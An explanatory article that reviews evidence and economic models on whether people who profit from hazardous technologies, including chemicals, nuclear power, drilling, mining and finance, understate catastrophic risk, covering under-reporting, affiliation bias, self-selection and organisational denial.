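# Incentives for industry insiders and institutions to understate catastrophic risk

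## What insiders estimate and how the estimate can come out too low

The people who design, run, finance or oversee a hazardous technology usually know the most about its dangers, and many of them earn their living from it. Governments, investors and neighbours rely on their estimates of the chance of a disaster, because outsiders seldom have the data to make their own. Economists, psychologists and historians of technology have therefore asked whether an interest in going ahead leads insiders to estimate the risk too low, and by how much. The question has come up over chemical plants, nuclear reactors, the Space Shuttle, virus laboratories, mortgage banking and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

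An insider is someone who has inside knowledge of a technology or business and whose pay, career or standing depends on it going ahead. Examples include a reactor engineer and a virologist whose grants pay for work on dangerous strains. An institution is an organisation such people work for or with, such as a company, laboratory, ministry or regulator, that has its own budget and reputation to protect.

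Catastrophic risk is the chance of a rare event with very large harm, ranging from a reactor meltdown or a financial collapse to human extinction. There is no agreed minimum level of harm. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which covers the developers of the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly specifies that the damage must come from a single incident. A 2022 US statute, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, reserves the term "existential risk" for the upper end of the range, outcomes that would result in human extinction.

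Tail risk is the risk from rare, extreme outcomes. Two businesses can have similar results on ordinary days, and even on fairly bad ones, but very different losses on their worst days. *Value at risk* is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated small share of days, say 1 percent. *Expected shortfall*, which *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) defines alongside it, is the average loss on those days. Suppose two banks each lose more than $10 million on one day in a hundred. If one loses an average of $12 million on those days and the other $500 million, they have the same value at risk but very different tail risks.

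### Measured, believed and stated risk

An insider's "estimate" can mean three things. Measured risk is a number from a procedure, such as an incident count or a model's output. Believed risk is the figure the insider would bet on. Stated risk is what they tell a regulator, a customer or the public. An incentive can lower any one of these without changing the other two.

Injury records show how a measurement can come out too low. *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace* (1999) describes a survey of 110 workers, along with managers and safety staff, at three industrial facilities. Fewer than 5 percent of the workers had officially reported an injury or illness in the past year, yet 30 percent had lost time or gone onto restricted work because of one. These workers plainly knew they were hurt, but some feared reprisal and others considered pain part of the job. Managers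 also wanted to reach zero reported injuries. The researchers thought safety bonuses had contributed, but said only a controlled comparison could establish this.

Later evidence on the bonuses is mixed. *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies in which 20 to 91 percent of workers had not reported their injuries or illnesses. In one of them, a survey of 1,020 carpenter apprentices, discipline for injured workers was associated with less reporting, while rewards for avoiding injury were associated with slightly more reporting, if anything. This suggests that punishment is more likely than rewards to discourage reporting.

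A measurement can also miss rare, extreme events without anybody hiding anything. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig owned by the contractor Transocean, killed 11 people. Transocean still told its shareholders that 2010 had been the safest year in its history, as measured by its two incident rates. Transocean (2011) explained the rates in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One was the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, so a death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. The other was based on a score for each incident's potential severity, with a maximum of 30 for a fatality. The managers responsible for the rig entered the score, subject to company review.

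Under the bonus formula, these two rates produced a safety payout of 115 percent of target. The board's compensation committee cut it to 67.4 percent because of the deaths, after the chief executive recommended a reduction. According to Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011), five top executives still received $898,282 in bonuses, a quarter of which depended on safety. Both rates may have been accurate, but they tracked frequent small injuries rather than the chance of losing a whole rig.

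At the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010, the people in charge recorded hazards internally but kept them out of the book that inspectors read. (The death toll is below California's threshold, but the mechanism does not depend on the size of the disaster.) *US Labor Departments MSHA cites corporate culture as root cause*, a December 2011 news release from the U.S. Department of Labor, reports the federal mine inspectorate's finding that the operator kept two sets of books. Hazards that staff entered in the internal production book did not appear in the official examination book. Safety+Health's *MSHA*, a trade-press account, mentions three dates on which this happened and notes that a second book is legal if the hazards also appear in the official one.

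Belief is harder to observe, and the best evidence comes from what people do with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked up the personal home purchases of mid-level managers who packaged and traded mortgages before the crash of 2007–2009. If these managers had privately expected a crash, they should have sold their houses, or at least not bought more. They bought more between 2004 and 2006, particularly second homes and more expensive replacements, and did worse than comparison groups of lawyers outside real estate and stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders. The managers could have hedged in ways that property records do not show, but the pattern fits sincere optimism much better than concealment.

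Their jobs may not have caused that optimism, since optimists may have chosen those jobs. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning roles at random. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) had 112 people play the buyer of a company, its seller, or an agent advising one of them. Everyone read the same file. Each agent then privately gave the experimenter a valuation and was promised cash if it came close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

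The gap in these private valuations was roughly the same, with no significant difference, whether Moore and colleagues gave the agents a flat fee, a share in the outcome or the hope of future business. The bias therefore seems to come more from working for somebody with a known preference than from the money, so putting experts on a fixed salary may not remove it. The effect was smaller among 139 professional auditors who judged hypothetical cases. They approved a firm's accounts 29 percent of the time when they imagined working for the firm and 21 percent when they imagined working for an outside investor.

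Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, also found that debaters at international competitions, where organisers assign sides by lot, became more inclined to believe factual claims that helped their side. The effect was only about a fifth as large as in earlier laboratory studies, but raising the reward for accuracy tenfold did not remove it. Experiments like these establish the direction of the bias better than its size, and none of them concerned a catastrophe.

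Within an institution, the three quantities affect one another. A low incident count reassures the managers who read it, and they repeat it in public in good faith. People in the same organisation can also disagree about the risk. NASA's engineers and managers gave estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk of failure that differed by a factor of about a thousand.

### Who gains and who pays

The gains from going ahead with a risky project are mostly private and come early: salaries, bonuses, promotions, publications, a rising share price. The losses come late, if they come at all, and fall largely on other people. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, put this into a formula for what an operator earns over *M* bonus periods. Slightly simplified, it reads:

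$$P = \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i \,\max(x_i - K,\ 0)\,\mathbf{1}_{i<\tau}$$

Here *x* is the profit in each period, *K* the hurdle above which the bonus starts, *q* the size of the position and γ the operator's share. The last factor drops to zero at time τ, when bad results end the job. A loss of one dollar and a loss of ten billion both add zero to the sum.

Suppose an operator keeps 10 percent of any profit. One business earns $10 million in half of all years and loses $10 million in the other half. Another earns $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and loses $990 million in the remaining one. Both break even on average, but while the job lasts, the operator collects an average of $500,000 a year from the first and $990,000 from the second. The second business also has a 90 percent chance of showing ten straight years of profit, against about 0.1 percent for the first. So the operator does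 best by concentrating the losses in a rare, enormous event, and by believing, or at least saying, that the event will not happen.

Real contracts are often structured this way. Transocean's executives could earn between 0 and 200 percent of their target bonus for 2010, so an accident could not make the bonus negative. They still had some exposure, since the company required them to own its shares. Taleb and Sandis count lost reputation as exposure too, and limit their argument to cases where the gains outweigh the lost reputation or people can shift the blame. They also concede that exposure may not be enough to make people careful, because overconfident chief executives sometimes invest heavily in their own firms and take more risk as a result. The mortgage managers with second homes are a similar case, since exposure gives people a reason to be careful only if they think they might lose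 something.

Limited liability extends the asymmetry from managers to owners, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a plant that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing $50 billion of damage. The expected harm is $50 million a year, but the owners' share of it is at most $1 million. A safety system that removed the danger for $5 million a year would cost a tenth of the expected harm it prevented, but the shareholders would lose money by paying for it. Insurance can narrow the gap if the insurer recognizes the risk and charges for it. It can also move the loss further from the people who make the decisions. Transocean, for example, had $950 million of excess liability cover when the rig exploded, and believed that contracts with others indemnified it against some of the claims.

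If the yearly risk of an accident is 1 in 1,000 and a year's pause removes it for that year, the pause prevents nothing in 999 cases out of 1,000. Its cost appears in the accounts immediately and is attributed to a particular person. Even in the remaining case, nobody sees the accident that was prevented, so an engineer who was right to ask for the pause gets no more credit than one who was wrong. The record of an engineer who keeps asking for delays will look like a series of expensive false alarms.

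### Why experience rarely corrects a low estimate

One might expect a mistaken estimate to be found out in time. For rare events a working life is too short. With a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the probability of getting through a 30-year career without the event is

$$0.999^{30} \approx 0.970$$

or about 97 percent. Now compare a colleague who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000. On that view the chance of a quiet career is 99.97 percent. Both people expected a quiet career and both will probably get one, so it tells them almost nothing about who was right. Someone who started out giving the two figures even odds should, after 30 uneventful years, have moved from 50 percent to 50.7 percent in favour of the lower one. Most people would feel a good deal more reassured than that.

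By the usual 95 percent standard, 30 years without an accident at one plant rule out only a yearly risk above roughly 1 in 10. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 accident-free years, which an industry of 100 plants can accumulate in 30 years. But if the true yearly risk at each plant is 1 in 1,000 and the plants fail independently, the chance of at least one accident somewhere in the industry during those 30 years is about 95 percent. Even then, nearly everyone who works in the industry will retire without an accident at their own plant and sincerely convinced that the work was safe.

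Insiders seem to estimate hazards better when they strike often. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984) cite earlier evidence that workers' perceptions of danger rise with the actual risk in their industry. An article in the magazine Regulation (1991) reports that workers at four chemical plants estimated their accident risk, on average, at the published rate. This is evidence against the idea that insiders cannot see danger, although a published rate that omits unreported injuries is too low, so workers who match it still underestimate the risk. Workers know people who have had such accidents, which gives them experience they lack for an explosion expected once in a thousand years.

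Incentives can also push estimates up, since a safety department or a research group that studies a danger can gain money and attention when the danger looks large. An interested party's low estimate isn't wrong just because that party benefits from it. The risk may really be low, and the insider may be the person best placed to know.

### What would count as evidence of understatement

Showing that insiders understated a risk requires evidence that their estimate was too low or that they did not believe it. A motive to understate the risk is not enough. Neither is affiliation bias, a systematic difference in experts' risk judgments that goes with who employs or funds them, because a difference between two groups does not show which one is mistaken.

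Private documents can show that insiders knew of dangers they didn't disclose. The two sets of books kept at the Upper Big Branch mine are about as clear as such evidence gets. But these documents usually become public through lawsuits and investigations, and lawyers pick out the damning ones. Cheng and colleagues mention the emails, famous after the crash, in which mortgage traders called their own products garbage. The home purchases of a wider sample of people in the same business suggest that they generally did not foresee the crash.

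Another test is what the same people say once the incentive changes, for instance under oath, after retirement, or when somebody pays them for accuracy. A higher figure suggests that they knowingly understated the risk earlier. An unchanged figure doesn't rule out bias, because they may have persuaded themselves that the risk is low. The agents in the experiment by Moore and colleagues stayed biased even when they were paid for accuracy.

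Comparing estimates with outcomes can reveal both, given enough outcomes. One accident is weak evidence against a claimed risk of 1 in 1,000, since unlikely things do happen. But if an industry claims a risk of 1 in 100,000 per plant per year and has three independent accidents in 10,000 plant-years, that is strong evidence against the claim. If the claim were true, three or more accidents would occur by chance in only about one in 6,500 such records. An event that has never happened has no record to count, so arguments about the largest risks, including human extinction, have to rest on the weaker kinds of evidence.

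## How experts' risk judgments differ by employer

Most direct evidence of affiliation bias comes from surveys of scientists who study the same hazards for different employers. The surveys mainly cover chemicals and nuclear waste, and they record opinions rather than probabilities. But the scientists have similar training and read much of the same literature, so ignorance is less likely to explain why their views differ by employer than why experts and the public disagree.

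### Toxicologists in three countries

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992), in *Intuitive Toxicology*, put the same questions to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 members of the public in Portland, Oregon. Slovic and others then adapted the questionnaire for Canada and Britain. In 1993 they mailed it to all 490 members of the Canadian Society of Toxicology and received 150 replies, reported in *Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues). The British version went to 857 toxicologists in 1994, and *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) analyses the 312 replies.

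Two of the statements concerned animal tests, on which toxicologists rely heavily. The general one was that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. The cancer one was that if a study finds evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will do so in humans. These are the percentages who agreed:

| Survey | Statement | Industry | University | Government |
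|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Cancer | 22.0 | 48.9 | 52.7 |
| Canada | General | 68.2 | 71.7 | 68.4 |
| Canada | Cancer | 42.1 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Britain | General | 51.7 | 36.9 | 50.0 |
| Britain | Cancer | 29.7 | 39.3 | 35.2 |

In all three countries, industry toxicologists were the least willing to infer human cancer from animal cancer. The gap between universities and industry was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. The Canadian groups had only 37 to 60 people each, so the margin of error on that gap is about 20 points. The British margin is about 13. Neither the Canadian nor the British gap would be convincing alone, but the agreement across all three countries is some evidence that the difference is real.

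In a shortened version of the American article, Neil (formerly Kraus), Malmfors and Slovic used the term "affiliation bias" for industry toxicologists' tendency to see chemicals as less harmful than other toxicologists did. They also reported that industry toxicologists were somewhat more confident than the others that animal tests in general predict effects on people, but less confident when a test pointed to cancer.

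It is unclear how much more confident they were in general. The later papers, which the American paper's three authors also helped write, describe the American groups as differing little on the general statement, and the Canadian groups barely differed either. Only the British figures clearly show the whole pattern. Agreement fell by 22 points from the general statement to the cancer one among industry toxicologists, but rose by 2 among university toxicologists.

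The asymmetry may reflect self-interest, since a chemical company would like regulators to believe an animal test that clears its product and to doubt one that suggests it is harmful. But it can also be reasonable, because when a test often gives false positives, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. Many toxicologists see animal cancer tests in roughly this way. Among all the British respondents, 85.5 percent agreed that these tests overestimate human risk because some of the cancers come from cell damage or other effects that occur only at high doses. This does not explain why university toxicologists, who presumably know the same argument, discounted a positive result less.

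The British toxicologists also rated the health risk from 29 hazards, and those at universities gave the highest ratings for most of them. They were over 15 percentage points more likely than those in industry to call the risk moderate or high for prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution at work, nuclear reactors, alcohol and suntanning. An interest in selling chemicals could explain the gap on drugs and workplace pollution but hardly the gap on suntanning, which suggests that the industry toxicologists were also less worried about risks in general.

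Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, gave a similar survey to 19 senior managers of a major British chemical company. The managers judged most chemical risks to be small, and rated them lower than British toxicologists did as a group. Their views resembled those of toxicologists in industry and government, but not those of academic toxicologists. The sample is small and comes from one firm, but the resemblance to government toxicologists is some evidence against attributing the managers' views to the profit motive alone.

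### Occupational health and nuclear waste

An earlier American study found wider gaps. In the late 1970s, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration proposed rules for identifying substances that cause cancer. The responses led Frances Lynn to suspect that scientists' technical assumptions depended on their views on regulation, which in turn depended on where they worked. She therefore interviewed 136 occupational physicians and industrial hygienists, who specialise in workplace exposures, for *The Interplay of Science and Values in Assessing and Regulating Environmental Risks* (Lynn, 1986).

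On one question, 27 percent of experts in industry agreed that a substance that conclusively causes tumours in experimental animals should count as a carcinogen, and so as a risk to humans, compared with 52 percent in universities and 69 percent in government. Each group had roughly 40 people, so the 42-point gap between industry and government is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Lynn also asked whether carcinogens have a threshold, a dose below which they do no harm. Eighty percent of the industry scientists thought so, against 37 percent of the government scientists. A regulator who accepts a threshold can treat some exposure as safe, but a National Academy of Sciences committee had found no conclusive biological evidence either way. The scientists were therefore relying on judgment, and Lynn's figures cannot show whose judgment was right. Government scientists aren't a neutral basis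 for comparison either, since an agency that controls hazards has its own reasons to find them.

Most of the industry scientists accepted safety rules. Two thirds wanted the regulations that protect workers from risks like cancer to stay as they were, and 89 percent supported reducing cancer risks even if prices rose. By contrast, 80 percent of government scientists favoured stricter rules.

The answers also varied with political preference. Among respondents who had voted for Carter or Reagan in 1980, 63 percent of those who believed in thresholds had chosen Reagan, compared with 30 percent of those who rejected them. Most industry scientists had also voted for Reagan. Lynn controlled for age, sex, region, religion and family background, but does not list politics among the controls. Part of the gap between employers may therefore reflect conservatives and liberals going to work in different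 places.

Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, compared the views of 1,011 scientists and engineers by employer, independently of field. Scientists in universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. The groups also differed in how willing they were to impose risks on people without their consent.

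Risk judgments also differed by field, with life scientists perceiving greater nuclear risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Barke and Jenkins-Smith describe these differences as statistically significant, but in a sample this large, even fairly small differences can be. On a yes-or-no question, a gap of about 6 percentage points between one half of the respondents and the other would be enough.

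Government scientists were the most cautious group in Lynn's interviews, yet federal scientists were among the less worried about nuclear waste. The work of the particular agency may explain this. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report on what is evidently the same survey, drew the sample from Colorado and New Mexico. Both states have extensive federal facilities that produce or use nuclear materials. (Sandia National Laboratories, a federal nuclear weapons laboratory, paid for the report.)

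If some of the federal scientists worked at such sites, their answers fit the idea that experts' judgments reflect their employer's mission, whether or not the employer makes a profit. That would match the experiment by Moore and colleagues, in which agents on a flat fee leaned towards their client about as much as agents whose pay depended on the outcome.

### Reviews of passive smoking

None of these surveys can show which group was right. Passive smoking is a better test, because researchers have since confirmed that breathing other people's smoke is harmful. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. They counted an author as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they knew that the author had received industry money or taken part in industry-sponsored activities.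 Two trained assessors rated the quality of the reviews without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written each review.

Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and affiliated authors wrote 29 of those. A full comparison also requires the number of affiliated authors among the other 67 reviews. The statistics that Barnes and Bero report fit a figure of two, which gives this reconstruction:

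| Conclusion | Affiliated | Not affiliated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harmful | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| Any other | 2 | 65 | 67 |
| Total | 31 | 75 | 106 |

The raw odds ratio divides the odds of a "not harmful" verdict in affiliated reviews by the odds in the rest:

$$\frac{29/2}{10/65} = \frac{29 \times 65}{2 \times 10} \approx 94$$

Barnes and Bero then adjusted for article quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, and got an odds ratio of 88.4 (95 percent confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). Affiliation was the only factor associated with an article's conclusion. The interval is wide because very few affiliated authors reached any other conclusion, so adding or removing one article would change the estimate a lot.

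The figure of two is an inference from these results. With one such review the raw ratio would be 191, and with three it would be 62. Two also gives a raw interval of about 19 to 458, much closer to the published one than the intervals for one or three. Because the reconstruction relies on the adjusted result, the similarity of 94 and 88.4 does not independently prove that the adjustment changed little. The association does not depend on the exact figure, since it would disappear only if affiliated authors had written about 50 of the 67 other reviews.

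In the reconstructed table, 94 percent of industry-affiliated reviews found passive smoking harmless, compared with 13 percent of the others, which makes the affiliated reviews about seven times as likely to reach that conclusion. *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a news item in the British Medical Journal, reported them as 88 times more likely, but 88 is the odds ratio. The same item reported that three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding, so some of the ten unaffiliated reviews that found passive smoking "not harmful" may have had industry ties that Barnes and Bero did not know about.

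Even this gap doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the tobacco industry could choose authors who already doubted the harm. The European Environment Agency lists funding and publishing supportive research among the industry's strategies. Choosing a sympathetic author less easily explains a change in conclusions within a single review. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents such a change in a review that the industry funded.

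Estimates of the odds ratio for sudden infant death from secondhand smoke ranged from 1.4 to 5.1, overlapping with the range of 1.7 to 12.9 for putting babies to sleep on their fronts. Supporters of tobacco funding argue that academic authors keep the right to publish and final approval of the text. These rights protect authors who want to resist a sponsor, but they don't stop a sponsor from choosing which authors to fund or from persuading them.

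### What else could produce the gap

The surveys recorded the views of people already in their jobs. Working for a company may change what its scientists believe, through motivated reasoning. People who were less worried to begin with may also choose industry (self-selection), or companies may hire from disciplines whose members worry less. Industry scientists may also know more about the hazard. Following the same scientists as they changed employers would help separate these explanations, but none of the surveys did so.

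Better knowledge explains some of the gap between toxicologists and the public. Exposure to a carcinogen doesn't mean that a person will probably get cancer, because the risk depends on the dose. In the American research, fewer than half of the Portland respondents and fewer than a quarter of a national sample recognised this. In Britain, 90.7 percent of toxicologists rejected the claim that an exposed person will probably get cancer. Most of the Canadian public thought natural chemicals less harmful than man-made ones, while more than four in five toxicologists correctly disagreed.

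Differences in knowledge are a weaker explanation for the gap between employers. British industry toxicologists had more experience of testing than academics. But the British survey also gave respondents the results of four studies of an unnamed chemical, on male and female rats and mice, and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Respondents with more years of experimental work, or who frequently worked with animals, tended to see stronger evidence. The correlations were weak (0.19 and 0.16), but they are evidence against the idea that hands-on experience makes toxicologists discount such findings.

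The data also left a lot of room for judgment. The US National Toxicology Program, which had run the studies, had its own expert panel classify the results, and only 8 of the 312 British toxicologists agreed with the panel on all four.

In Canada, where toxicologists saw the same results, women and people who thought nuclear power plants risky were more likely to find evidence of cancer. A toxicologist's opinion of nuclear power should not affect how they interpret tumours in rats. Gender, views on nuclear power and answers to two other questions together accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in the toxicologists' judgments. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers used a procedure that selects the strongest predictors from a long list.

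The share of women also differs between employers. Women made up 38 percent of the British university respondents and 23 percent of those in industry, and they were more likely than men to rate 27 of the 29 hazards as moderate or high risks. But even if women were 20 percentage points more likely than men to give such a rating, the difference in staffing would produce a gap of only about 3 points between universities and industry, and several of the actual gaps exceeded 15. Differences in discipline don't fully explain the gaps either, since the gap Barke and Jenkins-Smith found between employers was independent of field.

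Political outlook is harder to rule out, and it can raise risk estimates as well as lower them. Slovic argues in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that worldviews and values influence scientists' judgments too, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise. Rothman and Lichter (1987) proposed in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that growing concern about new technologies among some elite groups was partly a stand-in for ideological criticism of American society, which would make the more worried experts no more neutral than those employed by the industry.

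The evidence on ideology is mixed, however. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that ideology was an important indicator of perceived nuclear risk among state legislators but not among scientists, which is hard to reconcile with Lynn's results. Experts do not always divide by employer either, since a panel of AI experts showed no such gap.

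## Who joins an industry and what its members come to believe

Risk estimates can differ between employers because of what people believed before they joined or how their views changed afterwards. People self-select by entering or avoiding a field according to what they already believe about its risks. Once they have joined, motivated reasoning can lead them to weigh evidence in favour of a conclusion that serves their interests, usually without noticing. Only motivated reasoning involves an error in thinking, but both processes can leave an industry full of people who sincerely consider it safe.

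### How sorting alone lowers the estimate

Suppose a company plans a hazardous plant, and many equally competent engineers each honestly estimate the chance that it will ever have a catastrophic accident. Their estimates follow a log-normal distribution (the logarithms form a bell curve). The median is 1 percent and the standard deviation is a factor of 10, so about two thirds of the estimates fall between 0.1 and 10 percent. The engineers whose estimates are below 1 percent take jobs at the plant, and the rest work elsewhere.

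The entrants are the lower half of the distribution, so their median is the original 25th percentile, which lies 0.674 standard deviations below the middle:

$$1\% \times 10^{-0.674} \approx 0.21\%$$

The typical employee's estimate is about a fifth of the typical engineer's, though nobody is biased or lying. Sorting can also continue after people join, if the more worried employees leave and the company promotes the less worried ones:

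| Group | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| All engineers | 1% |
| Entrants (estimate below 1%) | 0.21% |
| Those who stay after the more worried half of entrants leave | 0.07% |
| Those promoted from the less worried half of the stayers | 0.03% |

Sorting is less strict in practice, because people also choose jobs for the pay, the location and how interesting the work is. If these other considerations vary as much between engineers as the risk estimates do, and count equally in the decision, the entrants' median risk estimate is 0.29 percent. It rises to 0.56 percent if they vary three times as much. Sorting therefore matters most where fear of the technology is a major reason to stay away.

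Companies can also sort themselves by how worried they are. If ten companies independently assess the same project and only the least worried one builds it, that company's estimate of the risk will typically be about 0.03 percent.

The model explains why insiders' estimates differ from other people's, but not whose are right. If the engineers' estimates differ only through random error, the median of the whole group is the better guide, and an entrant who understood the sorting would raise their own estimate. But if the best-informed engineers found the plant safe, the entrants may be closer to the truth.

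A field that recruits people because they fear a technology, as some AI companies have done, will show the opposite pattern. If only engineers with risk estimates above 1 percent join a group that studies the plant's dangers, the group's median estimate is 4.7 percent, about 22 times the median inside the plant. Members of each group will then mostly meet colleagues who share their view.

Some evidence suggests that this sorting happens in ordinary jobs. In *Uncertainty over Fatality Risks and the Value of Statistical Life*, Chikitani (2021) argues that when workers are unsure how dangerous a job is, those who take it tend to be the ones who think it is relatively safe. If so, bad news about the job's safety should make some of them leave.

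Chikitani used Brazilian employment records to follow people whose co-worker in the same workplace and occupation had died in a work accident. The comparison group had lost a co-worker to a cause unrelated to work, so both groups experienced grief and disruption. The work-related deaths raised the chance of quitting that year by 1.29 percentage points, or 16 percent.

Workers who had been in the job for at least three years did not react. Chikitani thinks they had already learned the risk from experience, but calls this tentative because people who stay that long may simply mind danger less. The newer workers' reaction shows that insiders can correct an optimistic belief when they get a clear signal, but there is seldom such a signal before a rare catastrophe.

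### Workers who decide that the job is safe

*The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (Akerlof and Dickens, 1982) models how people's beliefs might change after they take a dangerous job. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I chose work that could kill me". The model assumes that people prefer some beliefs to others, have some control over what they believe, and keep a belief once they have adopted it.

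A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates this. In the first year no protection exists, and a worker who recognises the danger suffers fear that they would pay $4,000 to avoid. In the second year safety equipment goes on sale for $2,000 and prevents an expected accident loss of $5,000. Recognising the danger therefore costs the worker $6,000 in fear and equipment, while a worker who decides the job is safe feels no fear, buys no equipment and bears only the expected $5,000 loss.

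Denial costs the worker $1,000 less, although it leads them to refuse equipment worth more than its price. A law requiring the equipment would reduce the cost to a worker in denial to $2,000. The worker in this example bears the whole loss from an accident. If most of the victims were other people, the worker's own expected loss would be smaller, and denial would cost them even less.

Workers' behaviour only partly fits the theory. Viscusi, in *Job Safety*, estimates that US workers receive about $245 billion a year (in 2004 dollars), or 5 percent of all wages, as premiums for the risk of injury. They would not insist on this extra pay if they generally talked themselves out of their fear. Viscusi and O'Connor, in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, describe workers who accept jobs without fully understanding the risks, learn about them from experience, and quit if the danger is too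 great for the pay.

These premiums show that enough workers see the danger to affect wages, but many others may not see it. In *Risk Perception, Dread, and the Value of Statistical Life*, Singleton (2024) compared workers' own reports of exposure to death on the job with actual death rates. The two were almost uncorrelated among workers without a high school diploma and more strongly correlated among the more educated. Poor information and denial could explain the weak correlation equally well.

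Familiarity also seems to dull people's sense of everyday dangers more than their sense of disasters. *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* (Seabury, Reville and colleagues, 2005) cites a survey by Rundmo of 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms, who mostly associated risk with disasters and major accidents rather than with their routine tasks. It also cites a study by Zimolong in which railway workers who couple train cars underestimated the risks of routine tasks and overestimated those of tasks with a dangerous reputation. These findings are evidence against the idea that working close to a hazard always makes a catastrophe seem remote, although workers who often think about disasters may still misjudge their probability.

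### How denial spreads through an organisation

The worker in Akerlof and Dickens's model decides alone. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asks when denial becomes contagious. Everyone in this model receives the same news about a joint project, so nobody is copying a better-informed colleague. Each member either accepts bad news or explains it away, and then decides whether to keep working on the project. Member *i* eventually receives

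$$U_i = \theta\,[\alpha e_i + (1-\alpha)\,\bar{e}_{-i}]$$

Here θ is the value of the project, *e* is 1 for a member who works on it and 0 for one who does not, and *ē* is the average for the other members. The weight of the other members' choices in member *i*'s outcome is 1 − α. Members also enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, which gives them a reason to deny bad news.

If continuing still does some good after bad news, colleagues in denial make the situation better than it would otherwise be. The truth becomes easier to accept, so denial limits itself. If continuing does harm, every colleague in denial makes the truth worse and therefore harder to face. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion". Two organisations with identical facts can then settle into different states, one realistic and one in denial, if

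$$(1-q)(\theta_H-\theta_L) < (1-\alpha)(-\theta_L)$$

and members' hopes and fears matter to them neither too little nor too much. Here *q* is the probability of good news, and θ with the subscripts *H* and *L* is the project's value after good and bad news.

If a project is worth +2 after good news and −2 after bad news, and the chance of bad news is 40 percent, collective denial can sustain itself only when colleagues' choices have more than 80 percent of the weight in each member's outcome. If the chance is 10 percent, the threshold falls to 20 percent. Collective denial can therefore sustain itself more easily when bad news is rarer. Bénabou concludes that the organisations most at risk work with new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, and have members who cannot easily leave. Where managers' decisions affect staff more than staff's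 decisions affect managers, the staff tend to adopt the managers' realism or denial.

There is little evidence from whole organisations. Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a firm or market, and relied on case studies and official investigations. Employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, held an average of 58 percent of their pension portfolios in its shares. Most never sold, though they could have at nearly any time. They seem more likely to have been confident in the company than to have been hiding doubts about it, but inertia or loyalty could also explain why they kept the shares.

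There is more evidence about individuals. Bénabou cites Choi and Lou's study of mutual fund managers, who traded more boldly after a year of good results but no more cautiously after a bad one. In laboratory studies by Eil and Rao and by Möbius and colleagues, people gave too little weight to bad news about how their intelligence ranked against others'. The bias disappeared when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, which suggests that it depends on whether the news reflects on the person.

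Later work has cast doubt even on that. Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, compared how people updated their beliefs about their own performance, about money they might win and about neutral facts. The errors were similar in all three cases, so a wish for good news may not be their cause.

### Experiments that assign people a side

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments with randomly assigned roles, based on a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Participants read the same case file and predicted what a judge would award, with a small bonus for accuracy. They then tried to settle in pairs.

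When participants knew which side they would represent before they read the file, the plaintiffs' predictions exceeded the defendants' by an average of $18,555, and 28 percent of pairs failed to settle. When participants learned their side only after reading, the gap was $6,936 and 6 percent failed to settle. Much of the bias therefore arose while people were reading the evidence. An engineer who learns about a technology while working for the company that sells it is in a similar position to the participants who knew their side first.

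The bias was also fairly easy to reduce. When the experimenters asked participants to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell from $21,783 to $4,674. Warning people about the bias did not help.

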